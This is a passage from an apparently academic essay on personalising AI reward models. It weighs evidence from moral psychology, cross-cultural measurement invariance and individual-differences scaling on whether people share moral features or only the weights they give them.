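In *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025), the robot asks narrower questions. It shows someone two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature, such as distance from the stove. The person can also answer that there is no difference, for instance because the stove is off in both. The robot learns that person's version of the feature from these answers, then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons. In simulations, this took a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as earlier methods to reach the same accuracy. Twelve people also taught the robot their own versions, which varied. Because the robot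 asks about features and preferences separately, it doesn't have to infer from a choice whether the person's features or preferences are unusual.

### More questions and no common scale

Bobu and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on robot learning and concluded that better-matched features always require more effort from people. In simulations by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, the robot asked 100 questions to learn a single feature before it asked about any preferences. The dialogue about respect took 16 minutes on average, so covering ten values at that rate would take each person more than two and a half hours.

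Personal features also make people harder to compare. If Ann and Ben see the same harm in every response, we can compare how much honesty each gives up to avoid one unit of it. If each has their own harm feature, one unit for Ann may not correspond to anything for Ben, and we can no longer tell from their weights who cares more about harm. Meulman and Verboon's method gives everybody's distances the same overall size before fitting, which makes the maps comparable only by convention.

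The respect models avoid part of this problem because each one only classifies an episode as respectful or not, so a developer can count their outputs as votes. Vote counts don't reflect how strongly people feel, however. Blair and colleagues leave combining their models to future work.

### Shared lists and groups

Most recent work on personalisation still pools only the features, an approach that *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes as the standard model in the field. *FaST* (2025), for instance, uses one list of discovered features and gets each user's weights from a questionnaire. A long enough list can deal with people who ignore some features or care about unusual ones, but it can deal with Cem, who sees more harm than others in medical answers, only if it happens to include a feature that separates those answers from the rest.

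Sorting people into groups is a compromise that lets members share the effort of learning their group's features, but it works only if the members are alike. In an analysis of the Dutch parliament that used two viewpoints, differences between members of the same group made up 79% of the remaining misfit. The analysis described the two groups well but many of their members less well.

Because each user provides only a few labels, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns shared features from everyone's recorded behaviour, without using labels, and then fits one reward function for each group of users. This keeps the number of questions low, but the groups can differ only in how they use the shared features.

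The value of personal features also depends on the task. Blair and colleagues ran a second study, in which nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option might harm someone. These participants agreed with one another more than those who had defined respect, and eight of the nine considered both the number of casualties and the traffic rules. With simple descriptions of the scenes as input, separate networks reached 79% accuracy and a pooled one 77%. With images, which are harder to learn from, the separate networks fell to 67%, while the pooled one stayed at 77%.

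## The case that people share weights and perceive different facts

Ann and Cem have the same weights but choose differently, because Cem sees three times as much harm in the frank answer. If most moral disagreements were like theirs, developers could pool the weights and concentrate on what people believe about the options. The most direct argument that most are like theirs comes from moral psychology, which has two competing theories of why liberals and conservatives condemn different things.

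### Five concerns or one

According to moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed, people everywhere are prepared to care about several kinds of wrong. The usual list has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* describes the political differences in terms of "moral weight". Liberals put more weight than conservatives on violations of care and fairness, and conservatives put more on violations of loyalty, authority and purity. In the score formula, the foundations are shared features and the weights are personal. (Whether the theory's questionnaires measure the same thing in every country is a separate problem.)

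Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, argue that people instead compare every act with a single template, in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The closer the match, the more immoral the act seems. A company director who hits a two-year-old matches the template closely, while a one-year-old who squashes an ant hardly matches it. Broken norms and bad feelings also contribute to moral judgment, but perceived harm is what makes an act seem immoral rather than merely odd or disgusting.

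Moral judgments depend on the harm people perceive. Schein and Gray cite the belief among Brahman Indians that an eldest son must eat a vegetarian diet after his father's funeral to purify the father's "death pollution", and that eating chicken would condemn his father's soul to eternal suffering. Anyone who believed this would have reason to condemn the meal, even without a separate concern for purity. *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2024) applies the same reasoning to cultural differences in general.

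Suppose Kim condemns burning a flag and Lou does not. One possible explanation, based on moral foundations theory, is that both see a disloyalty of 1 in the act, but Kim gives disloyalty a weight of −2 and Lou gives it a weight of 0. Another, based on dyadic morality, is that both give harm a weight of −1, but Kim sees a harm of 2 and Lou sees none. Under both explanations, Kim's score is −2 and Lou's is 0.

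### Assumptions of vulnerability

Dyadic morality has to explain why people see harm in different places. Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* that people do so because they make different "assumptions of vulnerability", or beliefs about who is especially susceptible to harm, mistreatment and victimization. According to Manne (2026) in *Management study finds political battles stem from opposing views*, they ran 12 studies with more than 6,000 participants in total.

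Participants rated how vulnerable various targets were on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers grouped the targets into four clusters called the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. One study had 932 participants, and another repeated it with 1,832 religious Americans. The table gives results from the 2024 preprint *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, which covered eight of the studies.

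| Cluster | Targets | Correlation with conservatism | Same, religious sample | Extra variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Rainforest, coral reef, Earth | −0.36 | −0.25 | 10% |
| Othered | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | −0.47 | −0.41 | 5% |
| Powerful | Authorities, state troopers, corporate leaders | 0.29 | 0.15 | 2% |
| Divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 0.26 | 0.08 | 4% |

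People judged acts against each cluster, such as burning a Bible for fun or reporting a family of illegal immigrants to the police. The last column shows how much vulnerability ratings improve predictions of these judgments beyond what people's politics and moral foundations scores already predict. The percentages are small partly because the predictors overlap, and this method attributes their shared predictive power to politics and foundations.

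The published paper adds a more direct comparison, in which 484 people gave their positions on eight issues, including transgender rights and health insurance regulation. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, reports that vulnerability ratings were much stronger predictors than moral foundations on issues involving the environment and marginalized groups. Across their studies, Womick and colleagues conclude that the ratings explain the link between ideology and moral judgment "usually better than moral foundations".

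Liberals and conservatives mostly agree on how to rank groups by vulnerability. Womick told Dolan that even people at the political extremes rate transgender people and immigrants as more vulnerable than police officers and CEOs. But liberals see a much larger gap between these groups than conservatives do.

The ratings seem to measure something real. They changed little over a week, and they predicted which of two real charities people chose to support, although some of those links in the preprint were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The researchers also flashed each target's name before a Chinese character and asked people to guess whether the character meant something vulnerable. These guesses correlated only moderately with the explicit ratings (0.31 to 0.45).

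### Are the weights really shared?

In dyadic morality, a person's weight on harm is how steeply their moral concern rises with the vulnerability they perceive. One study in the preprint measured this slope by asking 381 people to rate 20 targets, from babies to robots and dictators, on vulnerability and on how immoral it would be to hurt them. Moral concern rose by 0.48 standard deviations for each standard deviation of vulnerability, and the slope did not differ detectably with people's politics. The 90% interval for the change in slope ran from −0.02 to 0.07 per unit of political orientation, so the difference between the two extremes could still be considerable. The result is still the best evidence in these studies for pooling the weights.

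If people differed only in the vulnerability they perceive, politics should no longer predict their moral judgments once a model controls for perceived vulnerability. In another study, 400 people judged six scenarios, three that liberals usually condemn more and three that conservatives do. With that control, the effect of conservatism fell from −0.47 to −0.29 on the liberal scenarios and from 0.39 to 0.26 on the conservative ones. Perceived vulnerability therefore accounts for about a third of the political gap, or slightly more. Some of the rest may come from imprecise ratings, different views of the perpetrator (which Womick and colleagues plan to study), or different weights.

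Other experiments suggest that people's weights differ. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes three studies of moral dilemmas in which liberals' judgments depended more on consequences than conservatives' did. There was no political difference in how much the judgments depended on moral norms. In *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, the researchers specified which political group each question was about. Conservatives still endorsed loyalty, authority and purity more strongly than liberals when the group was moderate. But when the group was conservative, conservatives also endorsed care more strongly than liberals did, which suggests that the answers partly reflect whom people have in mind.

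Personal weights on the moral foundations have a problem too, because they may not carry over from one issue to another. *Values in Context*, by Teas, Hanson and colleagues, reports five studies of 3,327 people in which political differences in how the foundations relate to moral conviction were inconsistent across four issues. A developer who estimated someone's weight on loyalty from one issue could therefore be wrong about their weight on the next.

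### Changing who seems vulnerable

Womick and colleagues also tried to change people's assumptions. They gave 506 people a story about the CEO of an investment bank who hurries past a homeless man when he asks her for money. Before judging her, one group wrote about how she might be vulnerable and another wrote about how he might be. A control group wrote nothing. The preprint gives these averages:

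| Group | Vulnerability of CEOs (1–5) | Wrongness of her behaviour (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about the CEO | 2.71 | 3.85 |
| Control | 2.40 | 4.34 |
| Wrote about the homeless man | 2.23 | 4.38 |

People who had thought about the CEO's vulnerability judged her about half a point less harshly than the control group did. Thinking about the homeless man's vulnerability made no detectable difference compared with the control group, probably because people already considered homeless people very vulnerable.

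This is evidence that the assumptions can affect judgments. However, the story takes place at the entrance to a garage when it is almost dark, so some participants may have written that the CEO was afraid of being attacked. Fear would excuse her for hurrying on, whether or not CEOs as a group are vulnerable. The participants also changed their ratings without receiving new evidence, after thinking about one side of the story, whereas Cem changed his mind because a study showed him that he was wrong.

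### The reply from moral foundations researchers

In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Schein and Gray cited one of their own papers on dyadic morality, in which only 12% of analyses showed a significant difference between liberals and conservatives. Haidt, Graham and Ditto (2015) responded to these earlier studies on the same blog, pointing out that the samples had only 79 to 111 people and that the analyses counted moderates as conservatives. Studies of that size will usually miss a difference smaller than half a standard deviation. These objections do not apply to Womick and colleagues, who used larger samples, measured politics on a scale and found many political differences.

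Haidt and colleagues also accused their opponents of switching between the claim that harm is the most common moral concern and the claim that every moral concern reduces to harm. Haidt's group accepts the first claim, at least for Western cultures, but rejects the second. Fairness, for example, kept appearing as a separate concern in the dyadic studies. In *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism*, Graham, Atari and colleagues (2023) also reject attempts to reduce morality to harm or fairness alone.

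Their most important objection for value learning is that dyadic morality may only replace one unexplained difference with another. If conservatives condemn flag burning because they see more harm in it, we still need to explain why they see more harm. Assumptions of vulnerability are one explanation, but they need explaining too. If Kim thinks the flag is vulnerable because she is loyal to her country, her weight on loyalty still helps explain her judgment.

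Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) argue in *Is Anything Sacred Anymore?* that people often condemn an act first and then construct a victim to match. One example is the outrage among American conservatives in 2012 over a rule requiring religious organizations' employees to have insurance that covered contraception. Under the revised rule, insurers would pay and nobody would have to use contraception. Another example is California's domestic partnerships, which gave same-sex couples the same rights as married couples but still offended many liberals, who wanted the word "marriage". Ditto and colleagues think both sides were defending something sacred and perceptions of harm came later.

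Schein and Gray partly agree. Their own theory says that people who judge an act immoral also come to see more harm in it, which makes it seem even more immoral. They add that perceptions of vulnerability are "often motivated", and cite research in which people who had just eaten meat were more likely to deny that similar animals have minds. If people condemn an act before they see harm in it, correcting their beliefs about the victim may not change their judgment.

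### Is vulnerability a fact or a value?

Womick and colleagues call their assumptions "informational", a term from the psychologist Elliot Turiel for beliefs about how the world works. They argue that the belief that children are easy to hurt is not inherently moral. They say this lets them avoid a circularity in moral foundations theory, which explains moral judgments about sex and religion using questionnaire answers that are themselves moral judgments about sex and religion.

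The researchers' own questions have a milder form of the same problem. One is about whether a target is especially vulnerable to "being harmed", and evidence could often settle that. The other two are about "mistreatment" and "victimization", terms that the researchers say people use when someone suffers from unjust treatment. Two people could agree on how often police officers are insulted or injured but disagree about how much of it is unjust. Participants answered the three questions so similarly that the researchers averaged the answers, so the results do not separate beliefs about damage from beliefs about injustice.

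Sacred objects are an even harder case. In a study of 396 people, the American flag and the Bible averaged 2.38 for vulnerability, compared with 1.36 for a frying pan and a block of concrete. On a separate scale of how alive things are, the flag and the Bible averaged only 1.40, compared with 1.06 for the other two. Womick and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability is "not simply metaphorical", because conservatives rated the flag and the Bible as more alive than liberals did. But by their own estimates, aliveness accounts for only about a quarter of the link between conservatism and seeing these objects as vulnerable (0.07 out of 0.26), and the rest could be reverence.

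Some dyadic researchers do not expect evidence to matter much. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, write that scientific evidence for the safety of genetically modified food "is irrelevant, because harm is a matter of perception". This position makes sense for psychologists who want to predict what people will condemn, but for a developer it removes the view's main attraction, that better information should bring people's choices closer together.

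It also makes the theory hard to test. *Moral Content Is Varied* discusses, but does not fully accept, Dahl's argument that one must separate two claims. The first defines immoral acts as those that result from perceived harm. The second says that acts already classed as immoral on other grounds always involve perceived harm. Only the second could be false, and it becomes harder to refute as the meaning of harm expands to include damaged souls and flags.

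Judgments of vulnerability therefore probably mix facts and values, in proportions that depend on the target. Marine biologists can measure how quickly reefs are dying, and surveys can count attacks on immigrants. Much less evidence bears on whether God can be mistreated. Even for a reef, people could accept the same forecast and disagree about whether the damage wrongs the reef itself or only the people who depend on it.

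### What a developer could pool

If moral foundations theory is right, a developer can pool the features but should keep the weights personal. If dyadic morality is right, the weight on harm can be common, and the developer needs each person's view of who is vulnerable. In the simplest case, though, the two approaches fit choices equally well. Suppose everybody agrees that option o does damage d꜀(o) to cluster c, and person i gives that cluster a vulnerability of vᵢ꜀. With a common weight w on harm, the score is

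sᵢ(o) = w · Σ꜀ vᵢ꜀ · d꜀(o) = Σ꜀ (w · vᵢ꜀) · d꜀(o)

The expression on the right is a weighted sum of four shared features with personal weights, the same form that LoRe and PReF use. If w is −1, and Kim gives the Environment a vulnerability of 4 and Lou gives it 2, a reward model will assign environmental damage a weight of −4 for Kim and −2 for Lou.

As with Ben and Cem, new evidence can show whether Lou differs from Kim only in his beliefs. If he does, a convincing survey of coral reefs should make him object to pollution as strongly as she does.

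To use this test, a developer has to ask about beliefs that evidence can correct, such as how much of a reef will survive or how often immigrants are attacked, and then check whether people's choices change with their answers. A change in the ratings alone is not enough, because framing can shift ratings without making anyone better informed. Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of Womick's co-authors, told Manne that messaging and media framing could change how people judge an issue. If choices follow the evidence, the developer can pool beliefs separately from tastes. If they don't, as will often be the case with the Divine, treating the difference as a mistaken belief would overrule people's values.

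## Do people share the same dimensions?

A single reward model and a model with personal weights both assume that people judge by the same features. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from questionnaires about morality and values that social scientists have given in dozens of countries. Social scientists check these questionnaires for *measurement invariance*, meaning that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in different groups.

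### What has to be the same

The tests use a simple model of how someone answers one item:

item score = intercept + loading × factor + error

The *factor* is something researchers can't observe directly, such as how much a person cares about purity. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines the *loading* as the effect of the factor on the item. The *intercept* is the expected score on the item for someone who is average on the factor. If the item "I believe chastity is an important virtue" has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5, someone 2 units above average on the factor should give it a 4.

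A loading multiplies a factor just as a feature multiplies a weight. The loading corresponds to the amount of purity in the statement, and the factor to a person's weight on purity. Two groups with equal loadings therefore see the same features in the same statements, even if one group cares far more about them.

Researchers usually test three levels of invariance, each of which adds a restriction to the level before. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, on one of the values in Shalom Schwartz's theory, and *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* describe them in much the same way:

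| Level | What must be equal across groups | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The number of factors, and which items belong to which | Saying that the groups have the same features |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing how a factor relates to other things, such as age or voting |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing the groups' averages |

The last level matters because equal averages can hide different intercepts. Suppose two countries answer three purity items, all with a loading of 1:

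| Country | Average factor | Intercepts | Average item scores | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Q | −0.4 | 3, 3, 4.2 | 2.6, 2.6, 3.8 | 3.0 |

People in Q care less about purity than people in P, but they agree more readily with the third item, perhaps because the translation made it milder. Anyone who compared only the overall averages would therefore conclude that the two countries care equally. The separate item scores show the problem, because Q would differ from P by the same amount on every item if the intercepts were equal.

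The test cannot detect a bias that shifts every item's intercept by the same amount. If people in Q had a habit of agreeing that raised all three intercepts by 0.4, every item would average 3.0, as in P.

To test a level, researchers add its restriction to the model and see how much worse the fit becomes. Many use the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 0 for a model in which the items are unrelated and 1 for a perfect fit. They usually want at least 0.90, preferably 0.95. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* treats a drop in CFI of more than 0.01 as a sign that a restriction is wrong.

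### Five foundations in 27 countries

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures the five concerns that moral foundations theory proposes. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, reports that the five-factor model usually fitted better than simpler ones, but that its fit fell well short of the usual standards. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.)

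The hardest test used a 20-item version and 8,055 students in 27 countries. The researchers randomly divided the countries into three sets of nine so they could revise the model on one set and check it on another. In all nine countries of the first set, the five-factor model produced a correlation above 1 between two foundations, which is impossible and usually means that a model has more factors than the data support. When the researchers combined the nine countries and looked for the five factors closest to the theory, only 10 of the 20 items loaded mainly on the intended foundation.

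A revised model ran properly in six of the next nine countries, with a CFI of 0.870. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI to 0.819, and requiring equal intercepts lowered it to 0.621. In the last set, the revised model ran in only two of nine countries.

Some of this may be due to the questionnaire. It had only four items for each foundation, and everyone saw the items in the same order, which can make neighbouring answers more alike. In the same survey, answers to two other questionnaires were easier to compare across countries. An international team had developed one of those from the start, whereas Western researchers developed the moral questionnaire.

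*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found more support for shared dimensions, using the short version in 30 societies. The five factors fit both WEIRD and other cultures, although the loadings differed between the two groups. Atari and colleagues point out that this analysis put all the societies into those two classes. Two large classes are much easier to fit than 27 separate countries, because averaging within each class hides the differences between its members. The result therefore suggests that five factors describe both averages reasonably well, but it doesn't show whether they describe individual countries such as Kenya or Japan.

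Translation is also a problem. When Atari and other colleagues compared Iran with the United States, they had difficulty translating an item about acts being wrong because they are "unnatural", and the original questionnaire failed at all three levels.

### When a factor is missing

The original questionnaire does better when comparing groups within one country, who share a language and much of their culture. In Sweden, 2,282 adults from a national panel completed the full 30-item version. Comparisons by sex, age, religiosity and politics mostly passed all three levels on most measures of fit. The clearest exceptions involved people with very little education or very low incomes. The questionnaire's designers developed it with highly educated online volunteers, so it may suit other people less well.

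A subset of 607 Swedes also answered questions about liberty, and the result for these questions depended on the number of factors. When liberty was one factor, requiring equal intercepts for the left, centre and right lowered the CFI by about 0.03, a clear failure. When it was split into freedom of lifestyle and freedom from government, the CFI fell by only 0.008.

Suppose people on the left average 4 on a lifestyle item and 2 on a government item, while people on the right average 3 and 4. With a single liberty factor and equal intercepts, whichever group cares more about liberty should score higher on both items, so the model can fit these averages only by giving the groups different intercepts. With two factors, the intercepts can stay equal, because the model can represent the left as caring more about lifestyle liberty and the right as caring more about liberty from government.

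People thus seemed to use the questionnaire in different ways because the model was missing a feature. The same could happen in a reward model with a single feature for harm. Before giving every user their own features, a developer should check whether splitting a shared feature would be enough.

Atari and colleagues split fairness in a similar way in their new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which has separate items for *equality* (everyone should have the same) and *proportionality* (people who contribute more should get more). Across 19 nations, scores on the two had an average correlation of 0.21. The correlation was highest in the United Arab Emirates, at 0.47, and was −0.04 in Belgium. A single fairness feature would therefore combine two concerns that, for many people, are only weakly related.

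### A new questionnaire and a looser test

The MFQ-2 has 36 items and six foundations. Atari and colleagues developed it with answers from 25 populations but tested invariance in only 19 of them, with 3,902 people, or about 205 per nation. A model with the same six factors in every nation had a CFI of 0.896. They call this strong evidence for configural invariance, though it is slightly below the usual cutoff of 0.90.

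The test also somewhat favoured the questionnaire, because Atari and colleagues had started with 50 items and used these same answers to discard 14 that did not fit one foundation cleanly. Even so, some of the remaining items fit badly. An item about loyalty in sports teams loads 0.36 on authority and only 0.10 on loyalty, and one that compares the body to a temple reflects authority more than purity.

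For the loadings and intercepts, the researchers used *alignment*, which doesn't require them to be exactly equal across groups. It sets each group's average on the factor so that most loadings and intercepts barely differ and a few differ a lot. If Q's average is 0, as in P, all three of Q's intercepts differ from P's, by −0.4, −0.4 and 0.8. If Q's average is −0.4, only the third intercept differs, by 1.2. Alignment would set Q's average to −0.4, because that leaves only one large difference. This is sensible when most items work properly, but it would mislead if most of them were biased in the same direction.

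| Foundation | Loadings that differed | Intercepts that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

By the usual rule of thumb, researchers can compare averages if no more than 25% of the parameters differ between nations. Every foundation except purity passes, though loyalty passes narrowly. The temple item varied most. The loadings correspond to the features, so they matter more than the intercepts for value learning, and almost all of them passed. But with 205 people per nation, small differences in loadings could easily go unnoticed.

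*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) found that the six factors also held up among 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana. It found only weak support for the two broader factors thought to underlie them, one concerned with protecting individuals and the other with holding groups together. A developer would therefore take a bigger risk by using just two moral features than by using six.

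The same answers can fail an exact test and pass an approximate one. Moral vitalism is the belief that good and evil are real forces that influence people and events. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale* reports a test on 3,202 students from 28 cultural groups. Requiring exactly equal loadings lowered the CFI, a measure of model fit, by 0.045, more than four times the allowed drop. The researchers then let loadings and intercepts vary slightly between groups, and let three of the five intercepts vary more. This model fitted well enough to compare averages across all 28 groups.

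The groups' averages hardly depended on which model the researchers used. The averages from the approximate model correlated at 0.99 with those from an exact model that fitted badly.

The results conflict partly because the studies tested different claims with different questionnaires. Broad moral concerns seem to recur in many populations, at least when the items are good and the model has enough factors. There is much less evidence that a given statement expresses the same concern to the same degree everywhere.

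### Does failed invariance matter?

Some researchers think these tests set the wrong standard. Much of the dispute concerns the World Values Survey and its measures of how strongly people value freedom and self-expression. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, recalls that he and Hermann Dülmer tried to test the self-expression index across countries, but their models didn't converge. Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who had long worked with such data, responded to such results by questioning the test.

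Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much of the failure is a mathematical result of survey scales having a top and a bottom. When nearly everybody in a country answers near one end, the items can't vary much together. Suppose half of a country says yes to one question and 98% say yes to another. Even if everyone who says no to the second also says no to the first, the correlation between the answers is only 0.14. In a country where half say yes to each question, it could be as high as 1. The loadings will then differ between the countries even if people understand both questions in the same way.

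Welzel and colleagues also say that such failures have no practical consequences, because the indices still relate to other variables as theory predicts.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already deal with the ends of a scale. They also find the appeal to expected relationships circular, because comparing relationships across countries already assumes comparable measures. They give two examples where ignoring failed invariance substantially distorts the conclusions. *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias* agrees that researchers can misuse the standard test, but uses simulations and survey data to show that bias can also affect the expected relationships.

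The two sides also disagree about what an index is. In the factor model, one underlying attitude causes all the answers, so the answers should correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat a value index more like a total exam mark, which can be useful even if marks in French and physics are unrelated. Meuleman and colleagues say this view needs more theoretical support than it has received. In their response, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) restate the arithmetical argument with a mathematical proof.

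The arithmetical point is sound within its limits, so a failed test is weak evidence that people understand the questions differently. The point has less force against reward models, because the Bradley–Terry model already allows for probabilities that flatten out near 0 and 1, much like the models that Meuleman and colleagues recommend. The exam-mark view is also less useful to a developer than to a survey researcher. A total can summarize a country well, but a reward model needs a measure of how much of each feature is in a particular response.

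### How many concepts of a finch?

All these tests sort people into groups before comparing them. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, instead let people's answers determine the groups. They recruited 1,799 Americans and gave each one target, an animal or a politician. Participants then answered 36 questions, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin, and saw every question twice. They gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so most answers were not guesses.

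A clustering program then looked for groups of people with similar answers. Before using the answers, it slightly favors having few clusters. For example, if nine people are in clusters of six and three, the tenth has a 60% chance of joining the larger one, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one and a 10% chance of starting a new one. The answers then shift these chances. The program assumes that two members of a cluster agree about as often as one person agrees with themselves, which is 88% of the time.

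Marti and colleagues estimated how many variants exist beyond the sample with a method ecologists use to count unseen species. Many clusters with only one member suggest that more variants remain undiscovered. If four clusters have one member each and two have two members each, the basic formula adds about 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen variants.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people gave yes-or-no answers about whether 105 adjectives applied to an animal or a politician.

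| Result | Animals | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Variants per concept, from similarity judgments | 5–13 | 9–19 |
| Variants per concept, from adjectives | 6–11 | 6–16 |
| Chance that two people share a variant (similarity) | 14–70% | 13–33% |

The estimates for the whole population were as high as 50 variants in the first experiment and 66 in the second. Even for a common animal, two people may be more likely to have different variants than the same one.

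But the similarity judgments do not show that people use different features. Dana and Eli share a map but disagree about whether B or C is more like A, so the clustering program would tend to put them in different clusters. Some of the variants that Marti and colleagues found could therefore differ only in their weights on shared dimensions, and a gradual range of weights could show up as separate clusters.

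The adjectives are better evidence because participants judged directly where something stands on a feature. Most participants agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but disagreed about whether he is interesting. Disagreement seems greater for evaluative words, the kind developers use for the features of a chatbot's answers.

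But even these answers have more than one explanation. Two people may find a seal equally graceful but require different amounts of grace before saying yes, which is a difference in intercepts. Marti and colleagues also acknowledge that participants may have understood the adjectives differently.

People were mostly unaware of the variation. After each similarity question, participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80%. Most participants whose answer almost nobody shared still thought they were in the majority. Annotators are therefore unlikely to warn a developer that they read "harmful" in an unusual way. Their comparisons won't reveal it either, because, as *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* points out, they don't record why someone preferred a response.

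### From groups to individual users

A questionnaire can pass every test of invariance between countries even if individuals within each country use different features. Suppose that in both P and Q, half the people think of purity as a matter of sex and the other half think of it as a matter of food. For an item about chastity, the loading is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 in both countries and the questionnaire passes. A model with shared features would still misrepresent everyone, because each person's loading is either 0 or 1.

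A factor model for a group describes how answers vary from one person to another, but one person's answers may not vary together in the same way. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) treat this as a separate problem in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*. Testing for it requires many answers from each person, which neither national surveys nor most preference datasets collect.

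If invariance fails because loadings differ between two countries, some people in one country must differ from some in the other, but the test does not identify which people. Sorting users by country would also help little if most of the variation were within countries. The similarity judgments produced many variants even though they all came from people in the United States, a sample that Marti and colleagues describe as relatively homogeneous.

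Choices between responses avoid one weakness of questionnaires, a uniform bias that tests of invariance cannot detect. If Q's habit of agreeing adds 0.4 to every rating, it adds the same amount to both options in a comparison and cancels out. A shift that affects only one item, like the third intercept in Q, does not cancel, so people in Q would choose that item more often than their weight on purity would predict.

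Developers need to know that each person's judgments are stable before they compare people's features. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotations don't express a real preference, and that checking this comes before personalising reward models or combining people's preferences. Someone who has no view about a pair may look like someone with unusual features. Marti and colleagues could partly tell these cases apart because they asked everything twice, and a developer could repeat a sample of comparisons for the same purpose.

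A developer could also run a version of the metric test on a reward model. They would learn one reward basis from annotators in P and another from annotators in Q, then fit new personal weights for people in Q on each basis. They would compare how well the two bases predict new choices in Q. The bases may look different even if they predict equally well, since remixing a basis leaves its predictions unchanged. If P's basis predicts these choices clearly worse than Q's does, and both countries supplied similar amounts of data on similar prompts, P's basis probably lacks something that people in Q care about.

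## Do personal weights predict what people choose?

Even if people share every feature, a developer may not need personal weights. A model with common weights is a special case of one with personal weights, so adding personal weights cannot worsen the best fit to past judgments. The useful tests are whether personal weights improve the fit by more than chance would, and whether they help predict judgments that were not used to fit the model.

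### How PINDIS tests the weights

Lingoes and Borg (1978), in *A Direct Approach to Individual Differences Scaling Using Increasingly Complex Transformations*, objected that INDSCAL reports personal weights without showing how well the shared map would fit without them. Their own procedure, PINDIS, starts with a separate map for each person and then adds freedom in steps:

1. Give all the maps the same centre and overall size, turn them until they match as closely as possible, and average them. The average is the group map.
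2. Compare each person's map with the group map. Turning, shifting or enlarging a map leaves its relative distances alone, so the program may do this freely.
3. Stretch or shrink the group map along its axes by personal weights, and compare again.
4. Let each person also turn the group map before stretching it, as in IDIOSCAL.
5. Instead of stretching whole axes, move each option separately towards or away from the centre.

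The measure of fit is r², the squared correlation between the coordinates on the two maps. A perfect match has an r² of 1. Lingoes and Borg would attach little meaning to the weights unless step 3 fits substantially better than step 2.

The fit without weights can be high even for someone with unusual weights. Suppose the options spread equally far along two axes, and one person shrinks the second axis to a fraction s of its width. Without weights, that person's fit to the group map is

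r² = (1 + s)² / (2(1 + s²))

This is 0.90 for someone who halves the axis and 0.50 for someone who ignores it. Personal weights would raise both to 1. So a person has to differ a lot from the group before personal weights can add much.

### Colours and political parties

Lingoes and Borg tried this on Helm's colour judgments. They built the group map from only the 11 tables from people with normal vision, then fitted everyone's map to it.

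| Judgments | Average fit without weights | Average fit with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 11 tables, normal vision | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| 5 tables, colour-deficient | 0.736 | 0.883 |

Most of the gain comes from two of the colour-deficient tables, which rise from 0.437 to 0.823 and from 0.496 to 0.754. Their unweighted fits are close to 0.50, the value expected for someone who ignores one of two equally wide axes. The other three tables gain less than 0.04 each. The weights pass the test here, and the theory of colour vision had predicted who would need them and on which axis.

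The second example uses a study by Hubert Feger of how 14 people saw six West German parties. On each trial, participants saw two combinations of a party and a distance, such as "nationalists, extremely far" and "Liberals, close", and chose the one that better described their own attitude. They judged all 630 pairs of combinations. Each person's map had 12 points, one for each party and one for each distance category. On the group map, the parties lay roughly along a line from the nationalists to the Communists.

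Here personal weights raised the average fit only from 0.773 to 0.778, and letting people turn the map as well raised it to 0.786. The 14 people's weights still look scattered when plotted, and an analyst who saw only the plot could easily take the scatter for differences in priorities.

The group map fitted one man very badly, at 0.155 without weights and 0.167 with them, while the other 13 averaged 0.82. On his own map, the line of parties folds back on itself at his favourite party. Feger tested him eight times over eight weeks and got much the same map each time, so error cannot explain the difference. He was a conservative aged about forty, and the others were psychology students with strongly left-wing views.

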